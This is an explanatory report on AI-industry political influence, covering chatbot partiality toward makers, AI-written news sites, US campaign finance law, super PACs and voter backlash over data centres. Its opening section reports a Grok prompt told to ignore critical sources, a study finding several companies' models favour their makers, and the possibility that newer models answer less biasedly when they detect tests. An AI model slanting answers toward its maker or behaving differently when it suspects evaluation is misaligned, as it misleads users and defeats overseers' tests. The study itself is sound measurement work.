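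Users discovered one clear case of political interference in February 2025, when they found that the prompt for xAI's chatbot, Grok, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. The case shows how easily someone can slant a chatbot and how quickly users can discover a crude attempt.

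In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether chatbots play down controversies about the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked questions such as whether an article was accurate or what it meant for the company's reputation. Other AI models then graded how favourable each answer was, without being told which model had written it.

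A simple average would be misleading, because some models are kinder about everything and some scandals are milder than others. The study allowed for both. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, one company's models score 0.60 on stories about their maker and 0.50 on other stories, while rival models score 0.45 and 0.50 on the same two groups. The company's partiality is then

(0.60 − 0.50) − (0.45 − 0.50) = 0.15

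A score of 1 would mean that its models were always as favourable as possible about their maker and as unfavourable as possible about everyone else. The actual estimates were:

| Maker | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
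| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance. Finke and Casper shuffled the scores a million times, and an effect as large as any of those four almost never appeared. They had also registered their method in advance, so they could not choose a test to suit the result.

The cause of the bias is much less clear. A company may have trained it in on purpose, or by accident, for example by training a model on employees' writing, which is likely to favor the company. Finke and Casper point to Anthropic's published principles for Claude, under which it should both be even-handed on political topics and avoid causing Anthropic reputational harm. A model that can identify its maker may also develop a tendency to protect it without anyone having intended this. Google's and Meta's models showed no such bias, which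 suggests that companies can avoid it.

In all four biased groups, the newest model was the least biased. Developers may be fixing the problem, or newer models may detect tests more often and give less biased answers when they do. At least 23 answers from two Claude models included a suspicion that the user was testing them, usually because a story was too recent to be in their training data.

The study did not measure whether anyone believed the answers, and it covered company scandals rather than candidates or laws. In experiments, chatbots have changed people's opinions, but nobody has shown that an AI company has used one to win an election or defeat a bill. The fear that a company could do so is still reasonable, because the bias was too small for a user to notice in a single conversation, and it took a large statistical study to find it. A company that slightly tilted its answers on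 one obscure bill might go unnoticed for months.

### Automated news sites

Companies can also use AI to produce news. *The Wire by Acutus*, a site with no named editors or reporters, launched on 29 December 2025 and had published 94 articles by late April. Detection software classified 69% of them as entirely AI-written, according to Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*. Model Republic began investigating after a "Michael Chen", who seems not to exist, emailed an AI safety campaigner to ask for an interview. Data left publicly accessible on the site showed that someone typically published an article 10 seconds after resolving the last correction suggested by the site's editing software. That software still rated 42 of the articles as not ready.

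Model Republic's headline says that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding" the site, but the published links are indirect, and Futurism's *Pressing Matter* calls the evidence "not a smoking gun". The site's articles had been shared on X only four times, twice by the head of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* reports that Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and that Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded the super PAC, Leading the Future. OpenAI's president is a major donor to Leading the Future, but OpenAI is a separate organisation.

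Both OpenAI and Leading the Future distanced themselves from the site, which had published nothing new by August, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). Almost all its articles supported issues and companies that Novus represented. Their subjects ranged from pharmacies to nuclear energy and franchising, so the site may have been a public relations firm's service for many clients rather than an AI company's newspaper.

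A site with few readers can still reach people if a chatbot cites it. Before the 2026 midterms, NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races. In 19 answers, about half, it cited websites that posed as local newspapers while promoting Democratic candidates, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). One of them, the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. ChatGPT listed that candidate first when NPR asked who in the district cared about affordability.

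NPR could not find out who ran the sites, and nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted to promote them. Google's products did not promote them, as Huo reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026). Whether a fake newspaper reaches voters through a chatbot therefore depends partly on how carefully the chatbot's owner screens sources.

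## Laws that limit or delay the purchase of influence

Nearly all the American spending described so far appears to have been legal. US law caps donations to politicians and also governs who may give, what political groups must disclose, which favours count as bribes and who may own a broadcaster. Most of these rules delay the purchase of influence or make it slightly more expensive, but do not prevent it.

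### Why the law caps gifts but not spending

In 1974, after the Watergate scandal, Congress capped campaign donations and spending. The Supreme Court upheld the caps on donations in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) but struck down those on spending. It reasoned that a large gift to a politician may be a bribe, or look like one, whereas a spending cap limits how much a person can say. The Court also held that the government may not restrict rich people's speech to give everyone else a more equal voice. American limits on political money therefore have to be justified as preventing corruption.

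Two rulings in 2010 extended this reasoning. *Citizens United v. FEC* let companies and unions pay for independent election advertising, on the ground that spending a candidate doesn't control can't corrupt the candidate. Two months later, a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that donations to groups that only spend independently can't corrupt candidates either, so the law can't limit them. An AI founder who may give a candidate only $7,000 can therefore give $100 million to a super PAC that supports the same candidate. The paperwork takes a few days, and the candidate doesn't control the super PAC's message.

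That loss of control is only partial. Campaigns post video footage and preferred messages on public web pages, where super PACs can copy them without private contact. In March 2024 the FEC also decided that campaigns may plan door-to-door canvassing with outside groups, which let Elon Musk's America PAC work closely with Donald Trump's campaign that autumn.

The Supreme Court removed another limit on 30 June 2026, when it ruled six to three in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC* that parties may spend without limit in cooperation with their candidates, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Limits on Political Party Coordinated Expenditures* (2026). In 2024 a party could spend at most $123,600 this way on a House candidate and $3.7 million on a Senate candidate, CBS News reported. Lawyers for the Democratic Party had defended the limits as protection against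 donors trading money for favours, according to OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026).

The caps on gifts to parties remain. Over two years, one person can give $265,800 to the general accounts of a party's three national committees, and another $1 million to its 50 state parties at $10,000 a year each. The party can now spend all of that in coordination with a single candidate, though the donor may not earmark it for a particular candidate. This is a large increase for an ordinary rich donor but makes little difference to someone who can already give a super PAC $100 million. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) predicts that the ruling will shift spending power towards the national parties, which might make candidates slightly less dependent on super PACs.

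### Companies, contractors, foreigners and straw donors

Federal law has barred companies from giving to candidates since 1907, but a company's PAC can still give a candidate up to $10,000. That cap seldom limited PAC giving even before super PACs existed. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that only 4% of PAC gifts to congressional candidates came close to it.

Companies have recently begun giving large amounts of their own money to super PACs. By June, they had reported spending $517 million on the 2026 midterms, nearly a third of all such spending since *Citizens United*, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026). Crypto, AI, other technology and online betting companies supplied 57% of it.

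Federal contractors, including AI companies that sell to the government, may not give to candidates, parties or super PACs while they are negotiating or carrying out a contract. But the ban covers only the company that holds the contract. Its executives may give their own money, and the FEC dismissed a complaint about Chevron's $2.5 million gift to a super PAC because a separate subsidiary held the government contracts. An AI company can probably avoid the ban the same way by setting up a subsidiary for government work in advance.

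Foreign citizens may not donate to or spend on American elections unless they are permanent residents. A foreign company's American subsidiary may fund a super PAC if it earned the money in the United States and Americans make the decision. Beckel and Ratliff (2020) warn in *Mystery Money* that foreign money could also reach super PACs through shell companies, which do little or no business.

In 2023, Maine voters banned election spending by any company in which a foreign government owns 5% or more. The ban would seem to cover TikTok's American business, because an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor owns 15% of it. In 2026 a federal judge permanently blocked important parts of the law, according to *Free Speech For People's Statement on the Federal District Court* (Erikson, 2026), published by a campaign group that supports the law.

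Straw donors, who give someone else's money in their own name, also break federal law. They can be hard to identify when they are new companies. Ardleigh Impact, a company incorporated in Delaware in October 2023, had given almost $2.6 million to Republican-linked super PACs by the following March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republicans pull cash through shell company acting illegally, complaint says* (2024). A watchdog group filed a complaint, arguing that a company so young had probably not earned the money itself. Delaware can register a company within a day for a small fee and does not require it to name its owners publicly.

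### What donors and super PACs can hide

Super PACs must name their donors, but sometimes not until after the election. The last report before the 2026 midterms covered money received up to 14 October, and the next was not due until 3 December. A super PAC that started on 15 October could advertise for almost three weeks without voters learning who had paid. *Pop-Up Super PACs with Undisclosed Donors Spent Millions Days Before Midterms* (Cook, 2026) reports that several new groups did this legally.

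A donor can stay hidden for longer by giving to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which then gives to the super PAC. At least $26 million behind a group of Democratic super PACs came from a nonprofit that was weeks old, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026). A watchdog has filed a complaint about it. AI money also reaches super PACs through nonprofits. By early November, Public First Action had passed $24.3 million to three super PACs that favour AI safeguards, according to the filings Koltai examined.

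This kind of secrecy can be expensive. A 501(c)(4) may not make elections its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on them. A donor who wants $10 million of anonymous election spending may therefore need to give more than $20 million, with the rest paying for lobbying or public education. A donor who already planned to pay for those gets the secrecy at no extra cost.

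The largest AI network, Leading the Future, has also hidden which firms make its advertisements and send its messages. It sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Its super PACs report their donors, but rivals and journalists can't easily see how the network works or whether anyone close to it profits.

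The Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter rules, complained to the FEC in May 2026 about the network's two main advertising arms, American Mission and Think Big. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), each arm had sent more than 90% of its spending to a Delaware corporation, and the two corporations were registered on the same day with mail centres as their addresses. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) argues that neither corporation is a genuine independent supplier, in which case the super PACs should have named the firms that did the work.

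The complaint may fail even if it is right about the law. Campaign Legal Center (2022) sued the FEC after the agency took no action over a similar arrangement in Trump's 2020 campaign, which allegedly sent more than $750 million through two firms with close ties to it.

### Whether anyone enforces the rules

The FEC needs four of its six commissioners to open an investigation or impose a fine. From the spring of 2025 it had fewer than four, and for most of the 2026 campaign it had only two. More than 300 cases built up, and about a third are close to the five-year limit for seeking a fine, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). FEC staff kept publishing donation reports, so the public could still see much of the money.

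The Senate was due to vote on 7 December 2026 on two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), who would join the two remaining Democrats. The FEC would then have exactly four members and could act only if they all agreed, so any one of them could block a case against an AI super PAC. Even a full commission has often split along party lines. In a lawsuit against the FEC, Lewicki (2024) describes how three Republican commissioners rejected a complaint about some $3.3 million, partly because the complainants could not say when the money had moved. Outsiders can rarely know this before an investigation.

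The Justice Department can prosecute deliberate violations without the FEC. Ryan Salame, an executive at Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX, pleaded guilty in 2023 to making donations in his own name with the company's money, and went to prison for that and another offence. Prosecutors got his records because FTX had collapsed. A donor whose company stays solvent runs less risk, and any fine would probably come long after the election the money was meant to influence.

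### Which favours count as bribes

Paying an official for a particular decision is a crime, but the Supreme Court has narrowed the definition of bribery. Governor Bob McDonnell of Virginia and his wife accepted about $175,000 in gifts and loans from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his company's dietary supplement. McDonnell arranged meetings for him and hosted an event. In 2016 the Court unanimously overturned McDonnell's conviction, because arranging a meeting is not by itself an "official act".

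In the second case, *Snyder v. United States* (2024), James Snyder, the mayor of a small city in Indiana, received $13,000 from a truck dealer after the city bought about $1.1 million worth of trucks from the dealer. The Court ruled six to three that the main federal bribery law covering state and local officials does not forbid a reward that nobody agreed on beforehand. Another law still forbids such rewards to federal officials, and some states have their own bans.

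Campaign donations have even more protection than personal gifts. Since a 1991 ruling, prosecutors have generally had to prove that the official explicitly promised to do something in return. A donor who hopes for a meeting or gratitude is safe from prosecution, and so is a super PAC that threatens to attack every legislator who supports an AI bill. No law caps gifts to a president's inauguration fund. According to Campaign Legal Center, earlier presidents usually set their own limits, but Trump abandoned that tradition.

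### Limits on buying media

Merger review causes the longest delays. The parties to a large deal must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and a full antitrust investigation often takes about a year. Antitrust law lets officials challenge a deal for harming competition, but not because of the buyer's politics. The FCC has more freedom, because it decides whether transferring a broadcasting licence serves the "public interest". That phrase is so vague that a government can bargain over news coverage before approving a deal, as it did with the buyers of CBS. The rule may therefore give a president influence over a rich owner without protecting the public from either of them.

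Only broadcasters face special ownership caps. A 2004 law capped the reach of one company's stations at 39% of American television households. Their actual reach can be much larger because the FCC has counted only half the households served by UHF stations, the most common kind. The FCC's ban on owning a newspaper and a television station in the same city ended after a 2021 Supreme Court ruling.

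Foreigners may own no more than 25% of a broadcaster's parent company unless the FCC approves a larger share. Rupert Murdoch, who was born in Australia, became an American citizen in 1985 so that he could buy television stations. An AI founder who is already a citizen can buy a newspaper or a podcast as soon as the owner will sell, or start one without anyone's permission.

### What changed after *Citizens United*

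*Citizens United* created a natural experiment by ending bans on corporate election spending in 23 states. The other states had no such bans. If the bans had been limiting corporate influence, politics in the 23 states should have shifted after 2010 relative to the rest. Three research teams made this comparison and reached different conclusions.

| Study | What it measured | What it found in states that lost their bans |
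|---|---|---|
| Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016) | Who won seats in state legislatures' lower houses | Republicans' chance of winning a seat rose by about 4 percentage points, and by 10 or more in several states |
| Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021) | State policies, sorted by how much they matter to companies | Policies that matter to companies became friendlier to them, and others did not shift |
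| Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2023) | State tax rates, tax breaks and revenue over ten years | No clear effect |

In a 100-seat chamber, the first result would mean about four extra seats. But the first election after the ruling was the Republican landslide of 2010, and the states that lost their bans included Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin, where Republicans took over the lower house that year. If voters in the states that lost their bans were already turning against Democrats more sharply than voters elsewhere, the estimate overstates the effect of corporate money.

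A Republican landslide less easily explains the policy shift that Gilens and colleagues found. They compared each state with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier policies had followed a similar path. If the landslide alone had caused the shift, policies of little interest to companies should also have moved to the right, but they did not.

Taxes may be a poor place to look for the effect. Most states have to balance their budgets, so a tax cut for companies means raising another tax or cutting a service, and voters notice both. Companies also disagree about taxes, because each would rather have its own tax break than a lower rate for everyone. Rules on lawsuits or wages cost the state budget little and can help many companies at once. A safety rule for AI models is more like these rules than like a tax cut. The tax study also covers only 23 states, too few to rule out small effects.

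These results suggest that the bans restrained companies somewhat. They are weak evidence of how much AI companies could achieve now, because direct corporate spending was much smaller in the years the three teams studied.

### Countries that cap spending

Other democracies limit political money more tightly.

| Country | Most a person may give | Most a national campaign may spend | May companies give? |
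|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $7,000 to a candidate for Congress, but no cap on gifts to super PACs | No cap | Not to candidates, but without limit to super PACs |
| Britain | No general cap | About £34 million for a party in the year before an election | Yes |
| France | €4,600 to candidates per election and €7,500 a year to parties | About €22.5 million for a presidential finalist | No |
| Canada | About C$1,800 a year to each party | About C$30 million for a party in 2021 | No |

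Britain has capped parliamentary candidates' spending since 1883. Alexander Fouirnaies (2021) collected data on more than 70,000 candidates between 1885 and 2019 and studied the effects of higher caps using changes in the formula that raised the cap in some constituencies but not others. Where the cap rose, candidates spent more, mainly on advertising. Fewer people stood, elections became less competitive, and sitting members gained a larger advantage. The British caps therefore seem to have helped challengers, although American opponents of caps often argue that they protect incumbents, who are already well known.

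A party can still depend on one donor when its spending is capped. In 2025 Christopher Harborne, a crypto investor who lives in Thailand, gave Reform UK £9 million, about a quarter of what a party may spend on a national campaign. The British government introduced a bill in February 2026 to tighten checks on donors and tie a company's gifts to what it earns in Britain. The following month it announced a cap of £100,000 a year on gifts from British citizens living abroad.

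France strictly limits campaign spending but has sometimes enforced the limits slowly. Nicolas Sarkozy's campaign spent almost twice the legal maximum in the 2012 presidential election and hid much of the excess behind false invoices. Officials rejected his accounts in 2013, which cost his party about €11 million in public funding, but a court did not convict him until 2021. Sarkozy lost the election, but if he had won, he could have served his full term before the verdict.

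France's caps on donations also don't stop the rich from owning media. The billionaire Vincent Bolloré could give a party only €7,500 a year, but his family's business empire includes the conservative news channel CNews. Israel also limits donations tightly, but Sheldon Adelson funded a free newspaper there. Capping donations without restricting media ownership may mostly change how the rich buy influence.

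Canada goes further by limiting what people and groups other than candidates and parties may spend on election advertising. Its Supreme Court upheld those limits in 2004, partly because they stop the rich from drowning out everyone else. The US Supreme Court had rejected that reason in *Buckley*, so the United States could not copy the Canadian law without a new ruling or a constitutional amendment.

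Since October 2025, European Union rules have required political advertisements to name their sponsors and barred sponsors from outside the EU from running them in the three months before a vote. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements in the EU before the rules took effect, which removed a cheap way for both billionaires and small new parties to reach voters. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, makes news outlets disclose who owns them and requires governments to examine how media mergers would affect editorial independence, but it does not cap how much one person may own.

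### Attempts to tighten the rules in Maine and Montana

In November 2024, about three-quarters of Maine's voters approved a $5,000 cap on gifts to super PACs. Under that cap, Leading the Future would have needed at least 20,000 donors to raise its first $100 million. Supporters such as the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who defends the cap in *If not now, when?* (2026), accept unlimited spending by super PACs and object only to unlimited gifts to them. A politician could promise a vote in return for a $1 million gift to a super PAC, and the bargain would be corrupt even if the group then spent the money independently.

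A federal judge blocked Maine's cap on gifts to super PACs in July 2025, relying on the same reasoning as *SpeechNow*. An appeals court in Boston heard the case on 29 July 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*), and there was no reported ruling by early December. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a government may cap such gifts, so the case could eventually affect the whole country.

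Montana is trying a different legal argument. States create corporations and decide what powers they have, and the state's Initiative 194 withdraws the power to spend on elections. Its supporters say this makes it a change to company law, not a limit on speech. About 65% of voters approved it in November 2026, in a state Trump had won by nearly 20 points, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Montana Tests a Novel Way Around Citizens United* (2026). Judges may see the initiative as a renamed version of Montana's century-old ban on corporate election spending, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2012 without hearing oral arguments.

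Either reform, if upheld in court, would make it harder to pool AI money. But *Buckley* would still protect a founder who personally bought advertisements without coordinating them with a candidate.

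## How large spending provokes opposition

A rich donor can legally spend almost any sum on an American election, but voters and rivals may react against it. Opponents can campaign against the donor instead of the candidate, which works best when the donor is famous and the candidate is not. Heavy advertising can draw attention to a subject the donor wanted to keep quiet. It can also bring in rival donors who would otherwise have stayed out, and gives candidates a reason to ask thousands of supporters for help against a billionaire.

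Spending is counterproductive only if the donor's side loses more votes from these reactions than it gains from the advertising. A defeat after heavy spending does not prove that this happened, because the candidate might have lost by more without the money.

### Musk and the Wisconsin Supreme Court

On 1 April 2025 Wisconsin voters filled a state Supreme Court seat that decided whether liberals would keep their 4–3 majority. Elon Musk, who was then leading Trump's cost-cutting drive, backed the conservative, Brad Schimel, who lost to the liberal, Susan Crawford, by 10 points. According to the news service WisPolitics, political groups aligned with Musk spent $21.7 million, and he gave $3 million to the state Republican Party. Those sums exclude the $100 his group offered to voters who signed a petition against "activist judges" and the $1 million it gave to each of three people.

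The two sides in the 2025 Wisconsin Supreme Court race spent nearly $115 million, about double the previous record for an American court election, set in Wisconsin in 2023. Crawford also had billionaire backers, including George Soros (Bauer, 2025, *Billionaires push spending in the 2025 Wisconsin Supreme Court race*). But her campaign focused mainly on Musk and accused him of trying to buy the court (Riccardi and Beaumont, 2025, *Elon Musk defeated in Wisconsin Supreme Court race*). He was an easy target because most of the state's registered voters already disliked him (Wisconsin Public Radio, 2025, *Poll Shows Many Don’t Know About Crawford or Schimel in High Court*), while 58% had no opinion of Crawford in late February (Marquette Law School Poll, 2025).

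Musk's involvement probably helped Crawford raise money. She collected $33.7 million, $17 million more than the liberal candidate raised in 2023, and $14.7 million of it came from outside Wisconsin. One of her advisers told WisPolitics that donors were looking for a way to "fight back". That fits earlier research. *Small Campaign Donors* (Bouton, Cagé and colleagues, 2022), a study of 340 million donations, found that small donors respond more than large ones to a candidate's prominence and to advertising.

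If Musk caused the whole $17 million increase, every dollar he spent brought Crawford about 69 cents. Her money also bought more airtime per dollar, because television stations charge candidates less than outside groups. If outside groups paid 45% more for each advertisement, and both sides had spent all of this money on television, the extra donations would have bought as much airtime as Musk's spending. Attributing the whole increase to Musk gives an upper limit, because Crawford began raising money in June 2024, months before he joined the race, and control of the court would have attracted donors anyway.

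It is less clear whether Musk reduced Schimel's vote. The same ballot included an election for state schools superintendent, in which Musk played little part. On election night, Schimel was losing by 4 points more than the Republican-backed candidate for superintendent. Even if Musk caused that whole gap, Schimel would have lost by about 6 points without him. Comparing the result with 2023 does not suggest that Musk hurt Schimel, because the liberal candidate won by 11 points that year, slightly more than Crawford did.

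Turnout also rose on both sides from 2023, by about 245,000 votes on the Republican side and about 280,000 on the Democratic side. Charles Franklin, the director of the Marquette poll, gave these figures in an interview with the Wisconsin programme *UpFront* that the liberal blog Crooks and Liars (2025) reproduced. He concluded that Musk "barely moved the vote margins at all" because his presence motivated Democrats as well as Republicans. Henrik Schatzinger, a political scientist at Ripon College, went further, saying that Musk had hurt Republicans more than he helped, according to Spectrum News 13's *What Tuesday's results tell us about Wisconsin, Trump and Musk* (2025).

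County results do not settle the disagreement. Riccardi and Beaumont point to Sauk County, where Musk's canvassers were active. Trump had carried it by less than 2 points in 2024, and Crawford carried it by 10. But Trump had won Wisconsin by about 1 point, so Sauk's swing towards the Democratic side was almost the same as the state's. Crawford's supporters also presented Schimel as an extension of the Trump White House, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Susan Crawford wins Wisconsin Supreme Court race*. Some voters may have been reacting to Musk's government job rather than his money.

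Musk almost certainly did not change who won. His $25 million gained Schimel very little, and may have gained him nothing.

### What voters do when they learn who paid

Musk's involvement in Wisconsin was widely publicized, but most donors are less famous. Political scientists have tested in experiments how voters react when they learn who paid for an advertisement.

Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, showed 1,213 people a real advertisement in which the super PAC American Crossroads attacked Democrat Robin Carnahan in Missouri's 2010 Senate race. The attack was less effective among those who then saw a list of the group's top five donors and the amounts they had given, according to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013). A news article naming top donors made no difference, perhaps because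 readers paid less attention to names in a long text. An article about the group keeping its donors secret weakened the attack most.

Who sponsors an attack affects how well it works, even when voters know nothing about the donors. Dowling and Wichowsky (2015), in *Attacks without Consequence?*, found that an attack helps a candidate more when it comes from an independent group, because voters punish candidates who attack their opponents directly. Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, found that unknown groups had the same advantage but lost it once people learned who their donors were. Groups with small donors did no better than groups with large ones, so hostility to big money does not seem to explain the result.

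These effects are small compared with that of the attack itself. *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (Dowling, Fowler and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 2,020 people saw an attack on a fictional state senator. The attack cut his rating by more than one point on a five-point scale, whatever the message at the end revealed about its sponsor. When the message named donors who had given as much as $3 million each, the damage was slightly smaller, but chance could explain the difference. A line saying that the group does not disclose its donors did not reduce the damage, although the news article about secrecy had weakened the Missouri advertisement. Viewers may simply miss a single line at the end of an advertisement.

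Groups can also choose names that reveal nothing. Lesenyie found that names such as "Citizens for Safety" can mislead people, and that the standard federal disclaimer usually had no more effect than no disclaimer. The political scientist David Primo argues in Philanthropy Roundtable's *What Social Science Tells Us About Forced Donor Disclosure* that donor lists add little because voters can already learn most of what they need from parties and endorsements. Philanthropy Roundtable campaigns for donors' privacy, but other experiments partly support Primo. When people chose between two candidates for governor, heavy reliance on one donor hurt a candidate only if people knew nothing else about the two. Once they also saw each candidate's party, ideology and experience, that effect disappeared, and only money from outside the state still reduced a candidate's support.

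Information about donors should therefore matter more in primaries, where party labels do not help voters choose. In one experiment set in a primary, about 500 Americans read about two candidates. Those who learned that groups with anonymous donors supported one of them rated their chance of voting for her about 9 points lower on a 100-point scale. Advertising also seems to move votes most cheaply in primaries, so donors may face the greatest risk of backlash in the races where their money is most useful.

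In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that people saw the information. In a real campaign, opponents have to pay to spread it unless the donor is famous enough for journalists to report it.

### The AI groups' retreat in 2026

Americans were already uneasy about AI when the AI super PACs began spending. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, half of adults said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. In a Gallup survey in spring 2026, seven in ten opposed building an AI data centre in their own area, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Neither question was about political donations, but large donors are unpopular whatever their industry. Pew found in 2023 that about 80% of Americans thought big campaign donors had too much influence over Congress.

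The New York primary showed how an attack can publicise its target. An early advertisement against Alex Bores argued that laws like his AI safety bill would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, and so told voters that he had written one. Shortly before the vote, Michigan Public reported that the advertisements, mailers and texts on both sides seemed mainly to have made him better known in a crowded field. The attacks also attracted new opponents. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire, launched a super PAC that spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores, adding to the money from Public First, the network that favours AI safeguards.

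After the primaries, AI money largely avoided close races. *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that Public First and its rival Leading the Future had together spent $50.7 million on primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by the end of October. By the article's calculation, just 5% of their direct spending, about $3 million, had gone to contested general-election races, though late spending in South Carolina may have raised the share.

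Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and feared losing their jobs to AI. The retreat may also have other causes. General-election advertising wins few votes, so a careful donor would spend more on primaries even if nobody objected to AI. Spending in safe seats can also win allies in Congress, and a few allies may be enough to block a bill.

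Leading the Future ended the election with money left over, so it could have spent more. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, spent heavily on Ohio's contested Senate race. This contrast makes it more likely that AI donors were worried about harming the candidates they supported, although Fairshake had an obvious enemy in Sherrod Brown and the AI industry had no comparable target in November.

Some candidates in close races moved away from what the industry wanted and, Sledge told the Intercept's podcast, tried to present themselves as the stronger supporter of AI safety and regulation. If candidates compete to promise strict rules, that is a problem for an industry network that spends money to prevent them.

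### Did voters object to the money or to the data centres?

Public First called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. The In These Times opinion article *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms* blamed the spending itself. But most commentators thought voters were angry about data centres. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) pointed to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) pointed to voters' support for candidates and ballot measures that would block construction.

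If voters dislike the money, donors can avoid trouble by giving less or hiding it better. But voters who dislike what AI companies build will probably resist those companies even if they stop giving to politicians.

The ballot measures are the best evidence that data centres mattered independently of donations. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026), an article from an advocacy outlet, reports that voters passed 44 of 47 local measures to restrict them, with 77% of all votes in favour. People were voting on construction in their own area, not on a candidate with AI donors. In the Gallup survey, 72% cited environmental or quality-of-life concerns. But the measures drew only about 266,000 votes, or fewer than 6,000 each on average, mostly in places where residents had organised against a project, so they don't show how strongly the rest of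 the country felt.

Newsweek tried to measure the effect on Congress by scoring each member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published, 13 were boosters. This does not show that boosters were more likely to lose, because the share of boosters may have been just as high among all Republicans in similarly close seats. A better test would compare Republicans in equally close districts who differed in their support for AI, and then separate those who had received AI money from those who had not.

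Both complaints came up in South Carolina. Darline Graham, the Republican senator, had received $4.5 million in AI money, but Annie Andrews's "Data Center Darline" advertisements focused on the cost of living and a data centre that Trump wanted. The donations made the accusation easier to believe, though it might have worked without them. Overall, the evidence suggests that data centres and the national swing against Republicans hurt the industry's candidates more than anger at its donations did.

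### Why opposition may not stop the spending

The advertisements may have made Bores famous, but he still lost, and legislators who read about his campaign will notice that. Leading the Future may think that example was worth $8.1 million, even though the winner also supports AI safety rules.

A super PAC can also avoid drawing attention to AI by advertising on another subject, as Fairshake did when it attacked Katie Porter without mentioning crypto. The experiments suggest that few viewers would have learned more from the disclaimer. The tactic works only until an opponent or a journalist identifies the donors, as happened in the 2026 Illinois primaries.

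Voters sometimes side with unpopular donors even when they know who the donors are. California's billionaires defeated the 2026 tax on their wealth even though they had an obvious personal interest in doing so, which the union behind the tax could easily point out.

Anger at a donor may also fade. Musk's defeat in Wisconsin did not stop Republicans from accepting at least $445 million from him for the 2026 elections, a year and a half later. Anger at data centres could last longer, because they stay in the neighbourhood after the campaign ends.

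### Which ways of buying influence attract less attention

In 2025 OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying, according to Michigan Public. The two AI networks spent almost the same amount on the 2026 primaries. Few voters could name a meeting that the lobbying paid for, but the campaign spending made Bores nationally known.

| Channel | What the public can see | Reaction so far |
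|---|---|---|
| Advertising in a prominent race | Advertisements and donor reports | Rival money for Bores and publicity for his bill |
| Donations in safe seats | Donor reports that few people read | Little |
| Lobbying | Quarterly totals, but not what lobbyists say in meetings | Strong opposition when the ban on state AI laws became public |
| Fellowships and think tanks | Grants and staff biographies | Critical press coverage about four years after the first large grant |
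| A close tie to a leader | Daily news coverage | Musk became a campaign issue within ten weeks of joining the government |
| Ownership of a newspaper | Changes in what it publishes | Readers of *The Washington Post* cancelled within days |

Lobbying avoids a public reaction mainly when the request is narrow. The proposed ban on state AI laws was so broad that many organised groups had their own reasons to read it closely, and lobbyists lost their usual advantage once those groups told the public about it.

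Funding staff and research attracts less attention because nobody has to win an election for it to work, but donors may wait years for results.

Donors who face hostility can also hide their spending. Sledge reports that the pro-Israel group AIPAC began concealing its election spending as opinion turned against it. Its candidates still win more often than not, according to the Intercept's podcast. An AI donor could do the same through nonprofits that do not name their donors. But if a journalist uncovers the arrangement, the secrecy will be reported too, and the Missouri experiment suggests that voters may object to the secrecy more than to the donors' identities.
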